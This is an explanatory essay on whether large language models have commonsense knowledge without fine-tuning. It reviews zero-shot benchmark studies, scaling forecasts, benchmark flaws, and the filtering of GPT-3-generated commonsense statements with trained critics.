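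## Do much larger models show commonsense without fine-tuning?

The larger BERT has only 340 million weights, so it might fail because it is small. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021, revised 2022), Li and colleagues tested this possibility without changing the models' weights. Theirs is the study most often cited for the view that size does not replace supervision.

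Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke describe the model in this study as having 7 billion parameters, or weights. The revised paper compares models of six sizes: 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the largest being DeepMind's Gopher. All six learned from samples of the same collection of web pages, news, books and code. They are left-to-right models, so they differ from BERT in design as well as size.

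The four benchmarks ask about situations, not about the properties of a concept:

- HellaSwag (10,042 questions) describes the start of an everyday scene, such as a dog trying to avoid a bath, and offers four endings.
- WinoGrande (1,267 questions) asks which of two things a sentence refers to. If someone who navigates with a GPS and a map gets lost when one of them is turned off, it must be the GPS.
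- Social IQa (1,954 questions) asks about people's motives, feelings and reactions, with three answers to choose from.
- PIQA (1,838 questions) gives a practical goal, such as making Halloween lanterns, and two ways to reach it.

The model scores each answer separately, and the highest score counts as its choice. For a question x and an answer y with n tokens, the usual score is

s(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

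the average log probability of the answer's tokens, each predicted from the question and the tokens before it.

### Answering without the question

Li and colleagues also calculated the same score without the question. One Social IQa question says that Tracy took a class on a trip and paid for everyone, then asks what she is like. In the answer-only test, the model is given only "giving", "selfish" and "very generous", and picks the most probable text. If the answers held no clues, this baseline would do no better than guessing.

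The table gives the 280-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Answer only | Zero-shot | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 22.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 20.3 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 13.9 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 7.3 |

PIQA has the highest zero-shot score but provides the weakest evidence, because the model was right 73.2% of the time without being given the goal. WinoGrande's 71.1% is more convincing, because the model scores close to chance when given only the answers.

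Larger models were also better at guessing from the answer choices alone. From the smallest model to the largest, zero-shot accuracy on PIQA rose by 17.9 points, while answer-only accuracy rose by 13.0. Zero-shot scores alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how much better the larger models were at matching a method to a goal. On WinoGrande, almost all of the improvement depended on the context.

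Subtracting the answer-only score can also remove some real knowledge. A PIQA answer that involves cutting glass with a spoon is bad whatever the goal, but rejecting it takes some knowledge of glass and spoons. The answer-only score doesn't distinguish such answers from badly written ones, so the last column is best read as a cautious estimate.

### Worked examples and a smaller, fine-tuned model

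Few-shot testing helped only a little. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 1.0 on PIQA, 3.5 on WinoGrande and 7.3 on Social IQa. A single example often made results slightly worse. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Social IQa to its unnatural wording, which the examples help the model interpret.

UNICORN, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter model's zero-shot score by more than 10 points on every benchmark, although it is about 25 times smaller. The gap was largest on WinoGrande and Social IQa. But UNICORN had been fine-tuned on six commonsense datasets that include all four benchmarks. Its lead shows that supervision improves scores, but it doesn't show whether the training taught the model facts, exposed it to the benchmarks' quirks or helped it use knowledge it already had.

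Another experiment suggests that missing facts were not the main obstacle on Social IQa. Li and colleagues added relevant statements from COMET, a model trained to write commonsense entries, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 48.6%. In an earlier study, adding statements of this kind had raised GPT-2's accuracy from 41.1% to 47.5%. Li and colleagues got 46.7% from GPT-2 without added statements, by changing how they posed and scored the questions. The statements may also have been unhelpful, so this is only modest evidence that the larger model already contained the necessary facts.

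#### The effect of scoring and format

Choices that have little to do with commonsense changed the results considerably. Li and colleagues varied the score, the prompt's format and whether they scored the answer alone or together with the question. They used the 7-billion-parameter model because the largest was too slow.

| Benchmark | Best choice | Worst choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 50.8 | 19.7 |
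| WinoGrande | 62.0 | 59.7 | 2.3 |
| Social IQa | 48.5 | 43.9 | 4.6 |
| PIQA | 78.7 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

They changed one choice at a time instead of trying every combination, so the full range could be wider. The score mattered most. One of the alternatives, pointwise mutual information, is

log p(y | x) − log p(y),

which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. It deliberately removes the advantage of an answer that is likely by itself, and this can lower accuracy on a benchmark whose right answers have that advantage. The two benchmarks with the widest swings are also the two with high answer-only scores, so part of the swing may reflect this correction and not an arbitrary sensitivity to format.

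### How the forecast turned out

To estimate what size would match people, Li and colleagues fitted a line to the six zero-shot scores on each benchmark:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(number of parameters).

Refitting the lines to the published scores gives gains of about 14 points on HellaSwag for each tenfold increase in model size, 6 on WinoGrande, 5 on PIQA and 2 on Social IQa. Extending the lines to human level gave a forecast that a model would need 1.4 trillion parameters for HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion for each of the other three.

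Several developers have since reported scores on the same benchmarks for base models, which have not yet had the main stage of training to follow instructions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares five very large base models and scores their answers separately, with worked examples for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) includes Social IQa results for a model with 27 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For PIQA and Social IQa, it uses a multiple-choice form that shows the model all the options together.

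| Benchmark | Human level | Forecast size | 280B model | Other base models, 2025–26 | Best base model in *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95 | 1.4 trillion | 79.1 | 88.9–90.9 | 88.4 |
| WinoGrande | 94 | Over 2,000 trillion | 71.1 | 79.3–85.2 | 91.7 |
| Social IQa | 84 | Over 10¹⁸ | 50.2 | 54.9 | 86.6 |
| PIQA | 95 | 102 trillion | 80.5 | 83.8–85.5 | 93.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 86.6% on Social IQa, which is above human level. The model is less than a thirty-millionth of the forecast size. It also came within two points of human level on PIQA, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model came within about two and a half points on WinoGrande. If these formats count, the forecast for the three harder benchmarks was badly wrong.

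However, the format accounts for much of the change. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scores 54.9% on Social IQa in Google's report but 81.2% in *Olmo 3*. On PIQA, its scores are 83.3% and 90.3%. The weights are the same, so the differences come from the test, most likely because a model can compare the options when it sees them together. Li and colleagues did not try this format, and the 26-point difference on Social IQa is much larger than the 4.6-point swing they measured there. Showing the options together would probably not have helped their smallest models, because models trained with little computing power typically perform at chance on multiple-choice questions.

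WinoGrande scores also depend on who runs the test. *Olmo 3* reports 86.4% for Qwen3 8B and 85.7% for its own 7-billion-parameter model. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the small Metis models, reports no more than 71.2% for either model or for the other open base models it compares them with. If one model scores 91.7% in one report and another scores 85% in a different report, the scores therefore don't show which model knows more.

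*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a base model of the size in the HellaSwag forecast, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scores 88.0% zero-shot, seven points below the human level. It is not quite the kind of model the forecast assumed, because it uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas Gopher uses all of its parameters. The forecast was already optimistic on its own data, since Gopher scored about six points below the fitted line.

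Gemma 3 27B reaches 85.6% on HellaSwag with less than a tenth of Gopher's parameters. On the line, a model of its size would score about 70%. Li and colleagues varied size while keeping the source of training text fixed, but later developers also changed the text and the training method. DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, while the whole collection that Gopher's text came from holds a little over 2 trillion.

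Li and colleagues were therefore right to doubt that adding parameters alone would soon close the gap. Their numerical forecast failed because it depended on everything else staying the same. They suggested explicit commonsense supervision or learning from images as better approaches. Some of the later progress may come from supervision, since developers now include questions and answers in the training data for base models.

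### Leaked questions and faulty questions

A high score could also mean that the test questions were in the training text. Gopher's developers removed documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks. For many later models, outsiders can't check whether this happened. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores how much developers disclose about pre-training, and every Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek release in its published table gets zero for disclosing overlap with test data. A zero does not show that the training text contained test questions.

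The faults in HellaSwag are better documented. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 questions and compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. Gemini found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 69% of questions, but in only 24% of the right endings. In 85% of questions, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible. One suggests improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The wrong endings have more errors because OpenAI's first GPT model wrote them, while the right endings come from existing text.

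Other faults lower scores. Gemini judged that 8.0% of questions have more than one correct ending, and that in 1.1% the official answer is not the best one. Even a model with perfect judgement would get some of these questions wrong, so the gap between 90% and 100% is weak evidence of missing commonsense.

Chizhov and colleagues removed the questions, much as Li and colleagues had. On average, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The table shows their results for two larger models beside Gopher's. The last two rows are for versions trained to follow instructions, which received all four endings and wrote the number of their choice.

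| Model on HellaSwag | With the question | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion, follows instructions | 92% | 70% | 22 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, follows instructions | 86% | 50% | 36 |

The first three models gain equally from seeing the question, although their overall scores differ by up to eight points. On this measure, the two newer models are better at recognising a plausible ending, but no better at using the scene to choose one. The instruction-following Qwen 2.5 comes within three points of human level, but it also picks the right ending 70% of the time when it isn't shown the scene.

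A model that had memorised the test could also succeed without the question, so the table alone can't distinguish leakage from faulty questions. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the pattern to faulty questions because it occurs in every model they tested. Gopher's result supports their explanation, since it scored 57% without the question even though its developers had removed documents that overlapped with the test.

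Li and colleagues found that their score favours longer answers, but they saw no link between length and correctness and concluded that this bias did not affect their results. Chizhov and colleagues, however, found that HellaSwag's wrong endings are often shorter than the right one. A small Llama model was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. HellaSwag scores that average over tokens, including Gopher's, may therefore be somewhat too high.

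Cleaning the benchmarks has not made them much more informative. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on the four benchmarks and on a filtered or paraphrased version of each. Except for the paraphrased WinoGrande, the new versions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals.

Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether the benchmark scores predict performance on eight other tasks that need unstated knowledge, controlling for model size and for scores on tests unrelated to commonsense. The benchmark scores improved predictions most consistently for two tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. They were little help in predicting how well models recognise sarcasm. Some of the tasks have very few examples, the smallest only 31, so the study may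 have missed weak links. Still, a high score on Social IQa is not good evidence that a model will understand people in other settings.

### Today's assistants

Current assistants do very well on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers started from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once. They kept only families whose first question was answered correctly by at least three out of four people. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries.

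The exam is mainly meant to measure consistency. Each model answers every question six times. If it is right five times out of six, its accuracy on a single try is 83%, but the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is only 1/3. A family of four questions counts as reliably solved when all 16 tries, four at each question, are correct. The five best models averaged 86% by this standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

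This drop is smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, 16 in a row would all be right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors tend to fall on the same few questions.

People answered correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. But they answered only the first question in each family, and each person answered it only once. This means there is no human figure to compare with the 86%, and the results do not show that people are more consistent.

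The exam also provides little evidence about commonsense. Only 16 of its 544 questions are categorized as commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects. The most relevant errors are the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that had changed. A strong association with a well-known text can still override the wording of a question, as it did when BERT completed "Talk? Birds can" with *talk*.

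These results show that a language model can answer most easy questions without being fine-tuned by its user. But the developers had already trained these assistants further after pre-training, so the results can't show what pre-training alone provides. DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned specialised versions of its V4 base models, improved them with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), and then trained the final models to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. Any of these stages could have contributed to a correct answer about a bear.

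Many assistants also write out reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues minimized this reasoning for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share of families it solved reliably fell from 44.7% to 8.0%. The reasoning uses knowledge in the weights, but models may learn much of the skill of reasoning with that knowledge in later training.

Using base models may not avoid the problem, because some now learn from more than ordinary text. After its main pre-training on 5.9 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens that included general-knowledge questions and answers and examples of following instructions. NVIDIA also included data in the style of fine-tuning examples when training its base model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that such data let a base model follow instructions about as well as models that have completed all their later training.

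A clearer test would start from a base model whose training text is public. Its developers could remove the benchmark questions and anything similar from that text, then test the model before and after adding the question-and-answer data. Each time, they would test it both by scoring the options separately and by showing it all the options together. If the multiple-choice score was already high before the data was added, ordinary text would be the source of the ability. If the score rose only afterwards, it would still be disputed whether the data taught the model something new or elicited what it already knew, but the dispute would now be about a part of what developers call pre-training.

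## Why are commonsense statements generated by large models filtered?

A multiple-choice test shows whether a model can recognise a good answer. When a model writes its own commonsense statements, some are wrong, so researchers often filter them before use. The filter is itself a trained model, which supports the view that pre-training alone is not enough.

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate a larger version of ATOMIC, a collection of human-written if-then statements about everyday events.

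### From ten examples to 6.46 million statements

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, first generated short events such as "X learns to type fast". Each prompt contained ten numbered examples, drawn at random from 100 well-formed events in the human-written collection. This produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written collection.

Curie, a cheaper version of GPT-3, then continued each event under seven relations: what X needed beforehand, what X intended, what happens to X, what X wants next, how X feels, how others see X, and what could prevent the event. Each prompt again contained ten worked examples. For the typing event, one generated prerequisite was "to have taken typing lessons".

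Ten continuations for each pairing of 165,000 events with seven relations make about 11.6 million statements. After West and colleagues removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million remained. They put the cost at about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for the human-written collection.

Three raters then judged each of 3,000 sampled statements, accepting a statement if it seemed true at least sometimes. They accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's statements and 86.8% of the human-written ones.

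### How the critic works

To raise that share, West and colleagues collected one human judgment on each of 10,000 generated statements. They first trained the larger RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence entails another, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 of the statements to predict the human judgments. The resulting classifier, called the critic, scores every statement, and a program drops those that score below a chosen threshold.

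The filtered distribution is

P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) · A(x),

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts statement x and 0 if it rejects it. Suppose that GPT-3 can continue "X spills coffee on a white shirt, so X" in only three ways, with these invented probabilities:

| Continuation | GPT-3's probability | Critic's verdict | Product | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes the shirt | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
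| soaks the shirt in water | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| drinks the shirt | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 makes them add up to 1 again. The critic can't add a statement that GPT-3 would never generate, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied, but it can remove good ones. If it wrongly rejected soaking the shirt, changing the shirt would have a probability of 1.

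### What stricter thresholds cost

The last column of this table multiplies the size of each collection by its acceptance rate.

| Collection | Statements | Accepted by raters | Acceptable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-3, mildest threshold | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| GPT-3, second threshold | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
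| GPT-3, third threshold | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| GPT-3, strictest threshold | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

Dropping the worst fifth of GPT-3's statements is enough to raise the share that are acceptable above that of the human-written collection. The strictest threshold discards about 4 million statements, but roughly two-thirds of those were acceptable, so rejection at that threshold is poor evidence that GPT-3 got something wrong.

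Many of the bad statements are badly formed rather than false. One event describes a person with "a fire in the bath", which makes any continuation useless. Other statements join two halves that make sense separately but not together, such as one in which someone can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.

West and colleagues estimated how much each type matters by measuring how well different critics rank good statements above bad ones. Average precision was 79.3% for a random ranking, 87.1% for a critic that could only score the event and the continuation separately, and 94.0% for the full critic. About half of the full critic's advantage over chance therefore does not depend on judging whether the event and the continuation fit together.

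### Students that beat their teacher

West and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model, to continue events, much as others had trained COMET on human-written statements. Raters judged the models' continuations of 1,000 inputs from ATOMIC's test set.

| Model | Accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no further training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on unfiltered GPT-3 statements | 78.4% |
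| GPT-2 XL, trained on human-written statements | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the 91.5% collection | 82.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, trained on the 96.4% collection | 87.5% |

GPT-3 scores lower here than the 78.5% for its own collection. West and colleagues attribute this to differences between rounds of rating and to the events, which people wrote this time. They describe the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure refers to the largest GPT-3 model, while Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, wrote the continuations in the training data.

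The student trained on statements that no critic had filtered is the most informative case. It still beat GPT-3 by 5 points, more than chance would normally produce with 1,000 judgements each. If GPT-3's errors all reflected consistent false beliefs, the student should have copied them.

A likely explanation is that GPT-3 picks each word partly at random and sometimes picks a poor one. These errors vary from one statement to the next, while good patterns recur, so a student model trained on millions of statements learns the patterns better than the errors. West and colleagues suggest something similar and add that the student may benefit from specialising in one kind of knowledge, but they tested neither idea.

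### Missing knowledge, noise or a knowledgeable critic?

GPT-3 may still lack some of the knowledge. West and colleagues tried using its own probabilities as a filter, and the trained critic did better at every level of strictness. We might expect a model that had learned which statements were wrong to give them low probabilities. But the critic's advantage is only weak evidence of missing knowledge, because probabilities also depend on wording and length, as the tests that score whole sentences showed.

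Filtering also improves the human-written collection. In a smaller experiment, a critic trained on that collection raised the acceptable share from 84% to about 90% by keeping only the 30% it scored highest. The writers presumably had ordinary commonsense, but some of their statements were careless or unclear, or the raters misjudged them. Needing a filter therefore doesn't prove that the source lacks knowledge.

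However, a good critic can make a source seem to contain knowledge it lacks. Suppose a program writes "bears have fur" and "bears have feathers" equally often. Once a critic removes the second statement, everything left is true, but the knowledge came from the critic rather than the program.

The human labels can't have supplied most of the critic's knowledge. With 8,000 labelled statements spread over 165,000 events, only about one new statement in twenty shares its event with a training example. For the rest, the critic has to rely on general patterns in the labels and on what RoBERTa had already learned. So the filter probably adds knowledge from a second pre-trained model as well as people's standards for an acceptable statement. The dispute over fine-tuning therefore applies to the critic too, since the 8,000 labels may have drawn out knowledge that RoBERTa already had.

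### When a cleaner collection doesn't help

In *CAR*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether filtering affects question answering. They turned GPT-3's statements into multiple-choice questions, with the true continuation as the right answer and continuations of two other events as wrong ones. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on these questions and tested the models on five commonsense benchmarks. They call this zero-shot because the models never trained on the benchmarks' own questions, although fine-tuning did change the models' weights.

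| Minimum critic score | Larger RoBERTa, average accuracy | Larger DeBERTa, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 63.1% | 70.5% |
| 0.7 | 63.8% | 70.8% |
| 0.8 | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| 0.9 | 63.1% | 71.2% |

The untrained models averaged 56.6% and 45.6%, so training on the questions helped a great deal. Filtering made almost no difference, and DeBERTa did best without it. The same paper gives 65.7% and 69.3% elsewhere for models trained on GPT-3's statements, so differences of a point mean little.

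Wang and colleagues blame vague statements. GPT-3 often wrote continuations such as "happy" or "do it", which suit many events. When one of these is used as a wrong answer to another question, it may fit as well as the right answer. A critic that checks only whether statements are true will keep these vague ones. Filtering improved West and colleagues' student models because raters judged whether the models' statements were true, but a model that answers questions also needs statements that distinguish one situation from another.

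The same experiments provide a rough baseline for GPT-3's 78.5%. In questions made from ATOMIC and GPT-3's statements together, experts found a plausible "wrong" answer, borrowed from another event, at most 43% of the time. Continuations that GPT-3 wrote for the event itself were acceptable far more often. Although the judges and the selection of statements differed, the gap is large enough to suggest that GPT-3 contributed real knowledge before any filtering.

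### Models as judges of human features

The more recent *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reversed the roles, with people writing the properties and language models judging them. The team asked 50 people to list features of everyday objects, merged near-duplicates, and randomly chose about 8,200 features. Most participants mention a long neck for a giraffe, but when asked, most also agree that a beer bottle and a cello have one. To find features that people accept but don't list, the team needed a judgment on every possible pair of concept and feature, about 6.4 million in all.

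Flan-T5 XXL, a Google model fine-tuned to follow instructions, checked each concept-feature pair that people had not listed and labeled 534,010 of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked those pairs, and a feature entered the norms only if both models labeled it true. This raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700, so the answer keys in the cloze tests may have left out many correct answers.

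To check the models, Suresh and colleagues had 556 people judge 10,545 pairs, with at least five judgements on each. They kept the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed and compared the models' verdicts with those. The measure was

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of true pairs that the models accept, the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs that they accept, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A system that accepts 84% of true pairs and 2.3% of false ones has a d′ of 1 − (−2) = 3. The two models together scored above 3.

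That is good discrimination, but the norms could still contain many errors because the great majority of the 6.4 million pairs are false. At the rates in the example, the models would wrongly accept nearly 140,000 pairs, about a quarter of all the pairs they accepted. The actual error rate may be much lower, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false positives could account for some of the added features. The check also left out the roughly 40% of pairs on which people disagreed, where a model's answer is hardest to assess.

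GPT-4o's second check may have removed very little from the final norms. Adding all 534,010 pairs to the features that people listed gives 699 features per concept, almost exactly the reported average. Either GPT-4o rejected few of Flan-T5's answers, or the 534,010 pairs already exclude the ones it rejected.

In a second test, people judged which of two objects is more similar to a third, in 1,424 cases where the old and new norms disagreed. Suresh and colleagues report that these judgments matched the new norms 86.2% of the time. For example, the new norms place an accordion closer to a flute than to a geyser. This shows that the added features are informative overall, but the test is a weak check on individual features, because a few false ones among 700 barely change how similar two objects look.

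### Newer models without a filter

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the recent figure most comparable to GPT-3's raw acceptance rate. They had GPT-4o write if-then statements about daily life in five countries and removed only duplicates and malformed entries. Two native speakers per country then judged whether each sampled statement was correct.

| Country | Written in English | Written in the local language |
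|---|---|---|
| England | 96.6% | – |
| Egypt | 89.2% | 82.8% |
| Japan | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| China | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Indonesia | 81.0% | 70.7% |

Most of these figures are above GPT-3's 78.5%, but the topics, raters and rating scales differ, so they don't measure progress precisely. The two columns are easier to compare because GPT-4o wrote about Indonesia in both. Its statements were 10 points more accurate in English than in Indonesian. A general lack of knowledge about Indonesia would lower both scores, so part of the error seems to come from expressing that knowledge in Indonesian. But the two sets contain different statements, and the Indonesian ones may cover harder material.

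Unfiltered statements about particular people, places and works also contain many errors. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes 100 million statements that GPT-4.1 generated about such entities. In a sample of 1,000, an automated check found 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) notes that this accuracy is well below other benchmark results. These statements are encyclopedic, so the error rate may be different for commonsense statements.

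Accuracy also depends on how much a model writes. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models for everything they knew about Wikipedia subjects. Reference texts supported 92.8% of what GPT-5 Nano wrote, but its answers covered only 8.9% of the facts in those texts. Gemini 3 Flash covered 34.9%, with 64.0% of its statements supported. When Claude Opus 4.6 used more reasoning, it wrote about twice as many statements per subject, and the supported share fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. A model that writes less can look more accurate without knowing more, much as a stricter critic raises accuracy by keeping fewer statements. GPT-3's 78.5% likewise comes from a procedure that required ten continuations for every event and relation.

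A large model can also act as the critic. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, asked GPT-5.1 for sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. One set, ordered from most to least plausible, has a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catching a football by hand on the pitch. With a detailed prompt, 28.3% of the sets passed every check, and 75.0% passed after up to three rounds of feedback from an evaluator model.

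The main evaluator was GPT-5.1, so this gain needed no critic trained on thousands of human labels. This suggests the model could recognise and fix many of its own mistakes. But the evaluator also decided which sets passed, so the revisions may partly have been fitted to its judgments. It agreed with eight human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, which makes the result more credible. Agreement was worst near the boundary between plausible and implausible, where people also disagreed most with each other. On sentences meant to be only somewhat implausible, the best evaluator was right just 57% of the time.
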